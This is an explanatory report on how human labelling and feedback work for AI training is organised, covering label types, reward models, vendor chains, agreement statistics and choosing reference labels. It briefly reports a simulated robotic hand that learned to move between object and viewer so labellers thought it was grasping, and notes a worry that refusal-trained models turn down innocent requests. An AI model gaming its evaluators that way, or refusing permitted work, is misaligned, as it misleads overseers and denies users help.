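# Organising human labelling and feedback work for AI training data

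## What human labelling produces and who takes part

Human labelling is paid work in which people record judgements about data, or write new data, so that an AI developer can train a model on it. A labeller may spend a shift marking pedestrians in photographs, or reading pairs of chatbot answers and choosing the better one. Companies also call labellers annotators, raters, evaluators or AI trainers. Projects for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026).

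Developers need this work because language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict the next word of text from the internet, which is a different goal from doing what a user asks, helpfully and safely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at OpenAI used human labels to close some of the gap. The team trained a model called InstructGPT on labellers' answers and rankings. Labellers preferred the answers of its smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but no training on human feedback.

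### The four products

The simplest label is a category label, which puts an item into one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a labeller marks a comment as "violating" rather than "fine" if it tells a stranger to get out of town or get hurt. Generative systems use such labels too. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) gives the example of a model that learns to write autopsy reports from material that workers have sorted and annotated.

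In a preference comparison, a labeller judges which of two or more model answers is best. For example, a user asks how to get wine out of a wool jumper. One answer suggests cold water and a wool detergent, the other suggests bleach, and the labeller picks the first. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the winner only has to be better than the alternatives shown, and that a model can learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong. Many interfaces also have labellers rate how much better the winner is, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers often discard these ratings before training and record only which answer won.

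Demonstrations take more effort, because the labeller writes the whole answer for the model to imitate. One sample prompt in Ouyang and colleagues' paper is a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home, so the labeller would have to write that story.

The fourth product is the rubric, a list of criteria, often weighted, for grading an open-ended answer. A lawyer writing a rubric for a request to explain a lease might give five points for stating the correct notice period and three for saying who pays for repairs, and deduct five for inventing a clause.

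Researchers also divide the field in other ways. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes labelling, evaluation and production. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course by survey researchers, separates labelling, which tends to be objective, from human feedback, which tends to be subjective. The second division does not exactly match the four products. For example, the course counts "Is this content harmful?" as feedback, but the answer is a category label, which can be hard to choose even though it is simple to record.

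### How human data enters training

Developers use category labels and demonstrations to train a model by imitation. They show the model an input, compare its output with the labeller's, and adjust the model to make the labeller's version more likely. Ouyang and colleagues began with this step, using demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts.

Comparisons take a longer route, through a second model. In the InstructGPT project labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so one sitting produced a lot of data. The team then fitted a reward model, which takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score r(x, y). For each pair, training reduces the quantity

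loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

with y_w the answer the labeller preferred and y_l the other one. The gap between the two scores stands for the odds that a labeller would prefer the first. A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of 1 means a probability of about 73%.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model towards answers that score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version trained on demonstrations. This stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. A rubric can replace the reward model. In that case a grader, commonly another AI model, checks each answer against the rubric's criteria, and the total becomes the reward.

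A mistake in a comparison or a rubric can affect more answers than a mistake in a demonstration, because it shapes the scoring of answers that no person ever reads. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a case from robotics. Labellers watched flat images of a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The system learned to move the hand between the object and the viewer, because to the labellers this looked the same as grasping it.

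Parts of the InstructGPT recipe are now out of date. In mathematics, a developer can often build comparisons automatically by pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one, and AI models now supply some of the preference judgements. Lambert writes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models. He says that, apart from comparisons, paid human effort now goes mainly into writing prompts and into tasks at the limit of what models can do.

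### From researcher to labeller

In 2022 there were few intermediaries between labellers and model developers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and through Scale AI, a vendor (a company that recruits and manages labellers for AI developers). They selected the contractors with a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room, so a labeller unsure about a prompt could ask the people training the model.

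Larger projects put more people between the developer and the labellers. The developer's researchers decide what behaviour they want and agree instructions with a vendor, which Lambert describes as intricate and full of corner cases. The vendor finds and schedules the workers, sometimes through another vendor. In early 2024, according to The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025), Scale AI asked the recruiting company Mercor for 1,200 software engineers because chatbot developers wanted training data for code. Within a project, some contractors label and others, the reviewers, check the labellers' work.

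People further from the model's development know less about what the data is for. The researchers know which model will use the data and can see whether that model improves. The vendor knows the instructions and the schedule but depends on the developer to hear whether the data is useful. Lambert warns that a developer without a working training pipeline will be slow to give that feedback.

Reviewers know the standard and the signs of bad work, but they have to keep some of those signs from labellers. One document Cox obtained forbids reviewers to tell labellers why they suspect them of using AI, on the grounds that labellers who know the signs can hide them. The rule is sensible for catching cheats, but it leaves honest labellers who come under suspicion without useful feedback.

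Labellers work from what the task shows them. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes OpenAI contractors who pick a task from a dashboard, read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of answers. The contractors know something of the aim. Their guides describe an excellent response, and according to internal documents they steer ChatGPT away from flattery and from presenting itself as human. They do not see the username and cannot ask the user what the prompt meant. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged the same gap in their own work, where labellers had to guess what users intended and could guess wrong.

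Labellers may not learn why a project ends, either. In a 2026 essay for WIRED, excerpted by Longreads, Ruth Fowler describes typing rubrics into a shared database and queueing on a 24-hour video call to discuss a task with a reviewer, until the workspace disappeared without explanation. This happened to Fowler on seven projects in three months. Another contractor told Cox about choosing answers at random, or choosing the worst on purpose, and added, "I'm not sure how much of a difference it actually makes". One anonymous account doesn't show how common sabotage is, but it does suggest what can happen when people never see the effect of their work.

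Everyone in this chain influences the model. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted InstructGPT to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to human values more broadly.

### The cycle of work

The work goes round in a loop. Take a developer who wants a filter for abusive comments:

1. Researchers write the labelling standard, the rules that settle which label is correct.
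2. Labellers apply it to a first batch of comments.
3. Reviewers check the labels, and somebody with the final say settles the disputed ones (adjudication).
4. The developer trains the filter on the batch.
5. Researchers run the filter on new comments and look for errors. Perhaps it flags people who are quoting abuse they have received.
6. They find out whether the standard was silent about quotation or the labellers misapplied it, fix whichever was at fault, and send out a new batch with plenty of quotations in it.

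Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers with experience of labelling projects. They found much the same sequence across disciplines, from designing the task to adjudicating the results, but their version ends with the finished labels. Steps 4 to 6 are the developer's part of the process, where a flaw in the standard may first appear.

Developers need to collect preference data in quicker cycles, because the answers being judged change whenever the model does. They therefore want on-policy data, meaning judgements of answers from the model in training or a closely related one. Ouyang and colleagues' method allowed them to collect new comparisons on their current best model, fit a new reward model, train again and repeat, although most of their comparisons came from models trained only on demonstrations. Lambert outlines a small contract of roughly $500,000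 in which the vendor delivers weekly batches for six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, so that the labellers and the developer apply the standard in the same way, and the developer expects to discard more of the early data. The model should be visibly better by week four or five, but Lambert warns that this doesn't always happen and that a first-time team may not be prepared enough to get a clear gain.

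### Agreement, and what it leaves out

When a team checks its labels, the number it usually reaches for is agreement: how often labellers give the same item the same label. Seven of Harvey and colleagues' ten interviewees calculated it. Percentage agreement is the number of matching items divided by the total. Its weakness is that two people can match by luck, especially when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

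kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the share of items on which two labellers would match if each assigned labels at random while using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose two labellers each go through the same 100 comments.

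| | B: violating | B: fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: violating | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: fine | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They match on 5 + 85 = 90 comments, so observed agreement is 90%. Each marks 10% as violating. By chance they would both say "violating" on 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of comments and both say "fine" on 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%, so expected agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

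Kappa is only 0.44 despite 90% agreement because, of the 15 comments that at least one labeller flagged, both flagged only five. The other 85, which both marked "fine", keep the percentage high. A third labeller who marked all 100 comments "fine" without reading any would also agree with A on 90%, but with a kappa of 0. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) includes this same table, with the labels swapped, along with others. In one, the two raters again agree on 90 of 100 items but never on the rare category, and kappa falls to −0.05. In another, the two categories are about equally common, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70.

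Statisticians disagree about whether kappa is too harsh here. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* (2024) describes the objection that two experts may both label most items "fine" because most items are fine, and kappa treats much of that skill as luck. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer Bangdiwala's B-statistic, which gives 0.88 for the table above, about double kappa. But that figure mostly reflects agreement on "fine" comments, and a developer building a filter needs to catch the violating ones. Shankar and Bangdiwala also report an older suggestion, which is to give agreement separately for each label. Here agreement is 94% on "fine" and 50% on "violating", and those two figures are more useful to the developer than any single index.

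Percentages from different tasks are hard to compare for the same reason. Ouyang and colleagues' training labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. If either answer is equally likely to win and there are no ties, chance alone gives 50% agreement, and kappa is about 0.45. That is practically the same as for the abusive comments, even though 72.6% is much lower than 90%. Harvey and colleagues add that agreement may not mean much for preferences, since people can reasonably like different answers.

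None of these figures measures whether the labels are right. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) divide labelling error into three parts, which come from the item, from the labeller's lasting habits or lack of expertise, and from passing lapses such as tiredness. Lapses, and habits that differ between labellers, tend to show up as disagreement, but error from the item may not, because a confusing item can mislead everyone in the same direction. In their illustration, two labellers see the claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression. Both mark it "unverifiable" on two separate passes, so they agree perfectly even though the correct label is "false".

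Casper and colleagues describe a similar pattern in feedback on chatbots, where labellers told to pick answers that satisfy certain constraints can come to share a preference for evasive ones. To catch a shared mistake, a team needs a reference label, often from an expert, that it treats as correct when scoring the others. Teams can usually afford these for only a fraction of their items.

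## Deciding what counts as a correct label

A team that scores labels against a reference label has to say where the reference label comes from. Suppose two labellers disagree about whether an online comment breaks a platform's rules. The team could reread the rules, ask a specialist in online abuse, collect more votes, or wait to see whether users report the comment. These methods can give different answers, and a model will learn whichever answers the team picks. Labellers will each decide for themselves what makes a label correct if the team hasn't settled this before the work starts.

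### Five authorities

A written rule suits products that have to treat everybody alike. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of social media companies, which moderate posts under long content policies. A set of Facebook guidelines that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages. These companies need labels that follow the policy, whatever the labeller thinks of it.

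No rule covers every case. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three AI models judged whether chatbot answers complied with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.42. In one case they disagreed about which disclaimers an answer about loan underwriting needed. The researchers designed the scenarios to put values in conflict, so everyday requests would probably cause less disagreement. Human judges might agree more or less than the models did, but they face the same gaps in the rules. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that people who rank model answers under conflicting or incomplete principles have to settle the conflict themselves, which gives them a lot of discretion.

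Expert judgement suits questions that take training to answer, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. But experts disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier readings. People who use the labels later may also be unable to tell what the expert knew. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes a much-used dataset of mushrooms whose labels, "edible" or "poisonous", come from a field guide. Mushrooms of unknown edibility went into the "poisonous" class, which is sensible advice for foragers but leaves researchers unable to tell which mushrooms the experts thought were poisonous and which they knew nothing about.

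Majority voting among labellers suits tasks that need only common knowledge. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 49,000 online workers in 167 countries checked whether pictures showed a given thing, and a picture was kept if enough workers agreed that it did. Voting works well against careless mistakes, because different people tend to make them on different items, but not against mistakes that labellers share.

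Sometimes an outcome decides the correct label, such as whether a forecast comes true or a program passes its tests. Once the outcome or test exists, this is the easiest way to decide a label, but it often measures a stand-in for what the developer cares about. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, mention COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its developers trained it on rearrests, so a person who reoffended without getting caught would count as not having reoffended. Software tests have a similar weakness, since a program can pass all of them and still fail on a case the tester didn't think of.

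The last authority is the labeller's own preference, which suits a developer who wants to know what people like. The labeller can't be wrong in the ordinary sense, but the answer can depend on how the developer asks. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of chatbot answers in two tasks. In one they scored each answer from 1 to 5, and in the other they chose between the two. Two people judged each pair, and the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

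In 12% of cases, a person's scores favoured one answer but their direct choice favoured the other. Two different people making direct choices picked opposite answers 19% of the time. Few pairs caused strong disagreement in both tasks. The overlap between the two sets of disputed pairs was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. A developer who discards "ambiguous" pairs may therefore be discarding pairs that were hard only in the format the labellers used.

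### One standard or a range of opinion

Röttger and colleagues reduce much of this to a choice between prescriptive and descriptive labelling. In prescriptive labelling, labellers apply a single belief that the developer has written into the guidelines. In descriptive labelling, they give their own views, so the dataset works like a detailed survey. A platform that wants a hate speech filter needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher who wants to know what different people find hateful needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues think either can be right for a project. They criticise datasets whose makers never chose between the two, because the labels neither follow a consistent standard nor show clearly what labellers think.

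A small experiment compared asking labellers for their own view with asking them to apply set criteria. Sixty labellers, split at random into three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second judged whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition.

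| Group | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The third group's result should worry developers. People in this group had a question that sounded objective and a definition to go with it, but they agreed with each other no more than people who were going by their feelings. The two groups also did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. A team that writes a one-paragraph definition and believes it has set a standard may only be collecting opinions. The second group's high agreement shows that people can apply somebody else's standard consistently, whether or not it is a good one.

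The decision also changes what a disagreement between labellers means. Under a prescriptive standard, it is a problem to fix, because either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate. In a descriptive project, it may be a mistake or a difference of opinion the team wanted to record, and the team can't tell which from kappa.

Prescriptive and descriptive labelling are expensive for different reasons. Prescriptive guidelines need an author who knows the subject and the data, and labellers need training and enough time per item to look things up. Descriptive labelling needs many people. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion takes dozens of labellers per item, if not hundreds, from the population of interest. One study they cite collected toxicity ratings from 641 people, but for only 15 posts.

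### Five sources of label problems

Even after choosing an authority, a team will find labels that look wrong. From 132 publications and ten interviews, Harvey and colleagues identified five sources of such problems. They are worth separating because they look alike in the finished data but need different remedies.

A platform forbids abuse of people but allows harsh remarks about animals. One labeller marks the comment "Someone should put that dog down" as "violating" and another marks it "fine". Any of the five causes could explain this disagreement.

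| Source | How the split could arise | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The thread shows that the "dog" is a politician, and the instructions cover this case, but one labeller was tired and skipped the thread. | Give the labeller feedback or retraining, and remove labellers who keep making the mistake. |
| Ambiguity | Both labellers know the target is a politician. The instructions forbid threats, but don't settle whether wishing that someone else would do the harm is a threat. | Add the missing rule, with this comment as an example. |
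| Impossibility | The labellers saw the comment without its thread, so nobody could know whether the dog was an animal. | Supply the thread, or drop the comment. |
| Subjectivity | The instructions ask whether the comment is "cruel", and the labellers have different ideas of cruelty. | Replace "cruel" with criteria that labellers can apply alike, or change the categories. |
| Identity | The developer wanted human reactions, and one labeller pasted in a chatbot's verdict. | Remove labels that come from outside the intended group, even if they look sensible. |

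The remedy for subjectivity assumes a prescriptive project. In a descriptive one the team would leave the question alone and keep both answers.

Managers often misjudge why labellers disagree. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which managers tended to treat all labels with low agreement as errors, so they rejected many labellers' work and did not pay for it. If the labellers disagreed because the task left out the thread, this punishes them for failing to do something impossible, and their replacements will do no better.

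Two inexpensive checks help. One is a "this item cannot be labelled" option, so people can report a missing thread instead of guessing. The other is a retest, where labellers see some of their earlier items again after a gap. A labeller who gives the same answers again but keeps disagreeing with an equally consistent colleague probably has a different opinion. A labeller whose answers change is more likely to be guessing or tired.

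Retests are very rare. Harvey and colleagues report that 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research mention one. When asked about the practice, one of their interviewees replied, "I don't know that that's ever been done". Nobody has settled how long the gap before a retest should be. A firm opinion and a labeller's consistent but private reading of an unclear rule can also look the same in a retest, so it is worth asking a few labellers for their reasons before rewriting anything.

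### Experiments on the choice of authority

Medicine provides a good test of whether the choice of authority matters in practice. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and doctors grade photographs of it on a five-point scale. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists independently grade 1,813 usable photographs. The specialists then discussed every photograph on which they had disagreed until they reached a consensus. This produced two reference labels from the same three people: a majority vote and an adjudicated grade.

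After adjudication by discussion, the specialists graded 210 photographs as showing moderate disease or worse. Their majority vote had missed 25 of these (11.9%), fewer than any specialist alone, each of whom had missed between 18% and 26%. A majority vote of three general ophthalmologists, who took no part in the discussion, missed 16%.

These figures don't prove that the consensus was right, because they use it as the standard. The specialists who produced it were also the ones who had voted, and Krause and colleagues had no later outcome to check it against. Still, the reasons for the discrepancies suggest that discussion brought the grades closer to the truth, since many involved things people can usually settle by looking again. A retina specialist reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus. The most common cause, at 36%, was a missed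 microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Another 20% concerned whether a mark was a real lesion or an artefact such as dust on the lens.

Discussion also improved the standard, by leading the specialists to find grey areas in the official definitions and agree on more precise ones. They also discovered that, for a related condition, some of them had been counting deposits over a wider area of the retina than the protocol specified. Adjudication had therefore dealt with both error and ambiguity, in Harvey and colleagues' terms.

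The choice of reference label then changed what the team learned about its AI model. Krause and colleagues scored models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased photograph a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. When they gave the model sharper images to detect mild or worse disease, AUC rose by about 1% at most against the majority vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated grades. A team that had only the votes could reasonably have decided that sharper images weren't worth the extra computation.

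Adjudicating every photograph would have been far too expensive, so the team adjudicated only 3,737 of those used in development, about 0.22%. They used these to choose the model's settings and trained the model on ordinary grades. The final model performed about as well as individual ophthalmologists. It also had more training images and a newer design than its predecessor, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from adjudication. Even so, it seems sensible to use scarce expert time on the labels that guide decisions and accept rougher labels for the bulk of training.

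Krause and colleagues varied the way of settling a fixed question, while Balagopalan and colleagues varied the question itself. They wrote four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, an apartment building's rules on dogs, and rules for forum comments. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code they used 2,000 photographs or pieces of text, and recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Twenty people labelled each item in each of two conditions.

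In the factual condition, labellers did not see the rule. They answered yes or no to whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. In the judgement condition, labellers read the rule and decided whether the item broke it. The factual condition produced more violations under all four codes, although the two conditions should logically give the same results. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. Among the meals that labellers found contentious, 63% received significantly different labels in the two conditions.

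The researchers wondered whether people in the judgement condition knew more about the setting. They ran a third version that explained it, for example by telling labellers that the clothes were for an office or school, and a significant difference remained. They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when someone stands to be found at fault. Ruling that a dog breaks the building's code has consequences for its owner that describing the dog as large does not.

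The gap carried over into trained models. When the team tested models against the direct judgements, those trained on factual labels flagged too many violations. They lost about as much accuracy as they would have if 20% to 40% of the training labels had been corrupted, or 50% to 95% of the data deleted.

How much this matters depends on which labels one thinks are right. The test used the direct judgements as the correct answers, so models trained on them had an advantage from the start. A landlord who wants the dog rule applied exactly as written might prefer the factual labels and regard the leniency as a fault. Balagopalan and colleagues call it an open question whether people should establish the facts first and then apply the rule. But a developer who wants to reproduce the decisions people would make should ask for the decision. A detailed standard doesn't remove this choice. Balagopalan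 and colleagues consider even Röttger's prescriptive group to have been answering a factual question, because it judged whether posts met criteria and not whether they broke a policy.

### Who defines the categories

Whoever sets the standard also decides which categories exist. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, argue that researchers have worried too much about the biases of individual labellers and too little about the clients who tell them how to interpret the images. They spent several weeks in 2019 at two image-labelling companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and held 24 interviews with labellers, managers and engineers.

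For one project, a company in Sofia labelled faces as training data for face recognition on phones. The client emailed instructions to mark each face as male or female, put it in an age band, and assign one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican. Almost all the company's workers were refugees from the Middle East, and none of the seven categories obviously covers people from there. Yet the labeller who managed the project said it was easy and that nobody had asked him any questions about it. The company's founder said that when in doubt they followed the client's interpretation, because it was usually the one that made sense.

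In Buenos Aires, a prospective client sent footage of a petrol station and let the labellers devise their own vehicle categories. They began with five, added several more, and debated whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. They didn't much enjoy this freedom, and a quality analyst described trying to guess what the client would value. Miceli and colleagues found that "quality" at both companies meant doing what the client expected.

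This evidence comes from two companies observed before the chatbot boom, but other work reaches similar conclusions. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) examines instructions for outsourced labellers and finds that they define an accurate answer as one that matches what the client believes to be true. Some of the instructions include the threat of a ban. A labeller who fears losing the job has little reason to mention that a category doesn't fit, so the client may never hear about it. In *Discipline and Label*, Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that a small number of people at large technology companies and leading institutions often decide which labels are correct, and that workers in poorer countries then apply these categories to data from and about societies they don't live in.

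Högberg and colleagues make the most general claim, that every ground truth is a construction, including those that come from instruments. In one of their examples, researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, with 74% accuracy. They then merged the types into five, and a new model reached 92%. Neither set of labels is the true one. The better set for choosing a rover's landing site is the one that keeps the distinctions the mission planners need, which can't be determined from the accuracy figures.

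One reply is that a product needs a single enforceable rule, because a platform has to remove a comment or leave it up, and two people who post the same words should get the same treatment. Röttger and colleagues make a similar case for prescriptive labelling, and add that written guidelines let outsiders see and dispute the chosen belief. That is an advantage over letting thousands of labellers apply their own unstated beliefs.

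Högberg and colleagues accept that developers have to fix a ground truth in practice. They want developers to record the choices they made and, where resources allow, to test a model against more than one set of reference labels. This seems right, and the eye study shows why it can be worthwhile. Their argument is most convincing for categories that could have been drawn differently, such as the seven ethnicities. It is less convincing once people have agreed on the categories, since a labeller who marks a speck of dust on the lens as a microaneurysm is wrong however doctors define the term.

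A single rule works only if it is actually written down and the people applying it can report where it fails. The Sofia project had a single standard, but its instructions didn't explain how to tell one ethnicity from another, and the client couldn't judge the quality of the labels from the absence of questions.

### When to keep several labels

Training data can have several labels per item even when the product needs one decision. Three of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees said some of their items were truly ambiguous, but that they had to produce a single label because the next stage of the project required it. The alternative is to keep every labeller's answer, and either combine the answers later or leave them separate.

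Keeping annotators' differing labels is most useful when they disagree because they hold different views and the developer needs to know it. Röttger and colleagues cite research in eight countries which found that people in all of them regard support for mass murder as very harmful, but differ strongly over sexually explicit language. A single label loses almost nothing for posts that support mass murder, but for sexually explicit posts it hides the fact that a filter with one worldwide setting will seem too strict in some countries and too lax in others.

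A developer can also train a model on the spread of answers, either to predict what share of labellers would call a comment abusive or to predict each labeller's answer separately. Röttger and colleagues report that in one study of abuse detection, models that predicted each labeller's answer beat ordinary models even at predicting the single combined label.

Keeping each labeller's answer also lets a developer change the cut-off later. Suppose 7 of 20 labellers call a comment "violating". A news site that removes comments when half the labellers object would leave it up, and a children's site with a cut-off of 30% would take it down. Both sites can use the same data if it includes the individual votes, but if it contains only the majority label, "fine", the children's site has to pay for the labelling again.

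There is less reason to keep several labels when labellers disagree because some made errors or fall outside the intended group. The extra labels then preserve mistakes, and a team that treats them as diversity of opinion will train its model on those mistakes. Where the written rule clearly settles the case, the model should learn what the rule requires.

A budget that would cover 10,000 items with one label each covers only 1,000 with ten labels each. But storing labels already bought costs very little, so it makes sense to keep them all, along with the instructions the labellers used, even if the model is trained on only one label per item. In the mushroom dataset, three classes were merged into two, and nobody can now separate them.

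## Writing and piloting labelling instructions

Once a team has decided what makes a label correct, it has to write instructions that people outside the team can apply. First drafts often fall short. Ouyang and colleagues kept amending the InstructGPT instructions as the project went on, because some were confusing or inconsistent and because the team came to understand better what it wanted to measure. Faults like these are much cheaper to find on a few dozen items than on thousands, so it makes sense to run a pilot. The work usually goes in this order:

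1. Define the categories.
2. Fix the unit, meaning how much text or how much of an image gets one label.
3. Rank any goals that can conflict.
4. Write examples, especially of borderline cases.
5. Have several people label a small pilot set separately.
6. Study the items on which they disagree, and ask for their reasons.
7. Revise the instructions.
8. Measure agreement again, on items that nobody has discussed.

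Steps 5 to 8 can repeat several times.

### Categories and units

OpenAI's 2022 moderation system is an early example of carefully designed categories. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that the system looked for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and that the team divided the first three into subcategories. Under hate, for example, labellers could choose threats and calls for violence, derogatory stereotypes, neutral mentions of a group, or hateful words quoted in order to comment on them. The last two were acceptable content. Markov and colleagues write that subcategories can greatly reduce disagreement between labellers. This is plausible, because a labeller who can choose only "hateful" or "fine" must guess how to label a quotation.

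But every new category also adds a boundary that labellers can disagree about. In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026), experts compared earlier and later paragraphs of Chinese government policy and judged whether the later paragraph continued, broadened, narrowed or reversed the earlier policy, or concerned a different one. On 119 pairs, two experts agreed 88.2% of the time about whether the paragraphs were related (kappa 0.73). With all five categories, agreement fell to 75.6% (kappa 0.53). Of the 20 pairs that both experts labelled as continuing, broadening or narrowing, they gave the same label to only seven.

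As the mushroom dataset showed, a team can merge fine categories later but can't split coarse ones. But a distinction that experts get right a third of the time isn't very useful. It seems best to add a category when the product will treat it differently or when labellers need somewhere to put a common confusing case. The pilot would then check that people can tell it apart from similar categories.

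The order of the questions also matters. Chang and colleagues first ask whether the two paragraphs concern the same policy, then ask about the direction of change. If labellers instead chose from a single list of five options, they could glance at a hard pair, see that the topics differ, and choose "irrelevant".

They also made the paragraph the unit of labelling, because one policy document can contain several unrelated actions. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of language that expresses praise or criticism, used sentences and found agreement too low for training a model. It suggests that labellers should mark spans, meaning the words that express the attitude. "The waiter was lovely but the soup was cold" contains two attitudes, and one label for the sentence doesn't show which one the labeller meant. The study adds that the instructions must state whether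 implied attitudes count. However, spans take longer to label, and people can disagree about where they begin and end.

### Ranking goals that conflict

Labellers who judge chatbot answers often have to weigh several goals. For the final evaluation of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks. The researchers allowed an exception when one answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medicine, law or lending.

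Suppose a user wants a packing list for a camping trip. One answer is thorough but gets the weight of a tent slightly wrong, and the other is accurate but lists only three items. Under the exception, the labeller would prefer the thorough answer. If the question were about a child's dose of a medicine, the labeller would prefer the accurate one.

When answers were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, labellers were instructed to give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the user, or to mark a tie if they couldn't tell. In other borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

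While collecting the training data, however, the team had told labellers to put helpfulness first. The other order would have required decisions about when a model should refuse a request, which the team left to later work. The team also worried that a model trained to refuse might turn down innocent requests. As a result, the correct ranking of two answers to a harmful request could be reversed between training and evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues disclosed this, but anyone who pooled the two sets of judgements would be mixing two standards.

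Some criteria are too vague for labellers to judge. Early in the project, labellers marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but the team dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. The team replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

A team collecting comparisons must also decide whether to allow ties. The InstructGPT interface encouraged them when two answers seemed similar in quality, but the team dropped tied pairs when training the reward model, so it paid for some judgements that it didn't use there. If labellers have to pick a winner, their choice between nearly equal answers is close to random. Allowing ties keeps some of this noise out of the data, provided that labellers don't use them to avoid difficult comparisons. In a pilot, the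 team can check for this by seeing whether some labellers mark far more ties than others on the same pairs.

### Examples, length and purpose

*SafeTutors* (2026), a project on the safety of AI tutors, gave its labellers three worked examples for each of 11 risks: one clearly safe, one clearly unsafe and one borderline, each with an explanation. The borderline example is probably the most useful, since labellers can usually handle the clear cases without help.

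Longer instructions can settle more cases, as the detailed guidelines did in Röttger and colleagues' hate speech experiment, but labellers may stop looking things up in them. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) saw a similar pattern in AI models in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. When they gave 13 language models longer, clearer instructions, most of the recent ones agreed more with human labellers, but two small models agreed less.

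Good layout makes long instructions easier to use. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written for people who use a moderation model, recommends headings and clear categories rather than an essay. The same layout should help labellers find a rule in the middle of a task.

Teams differ on how much they tell labellers about the purpose of a task. Ouyang and colleagues began one set of instructions by explaining that they wanted to know how well their models could write non-toxic text even after a toxic opening. This makes it clear that a response can be good even when the prompt is toxic.

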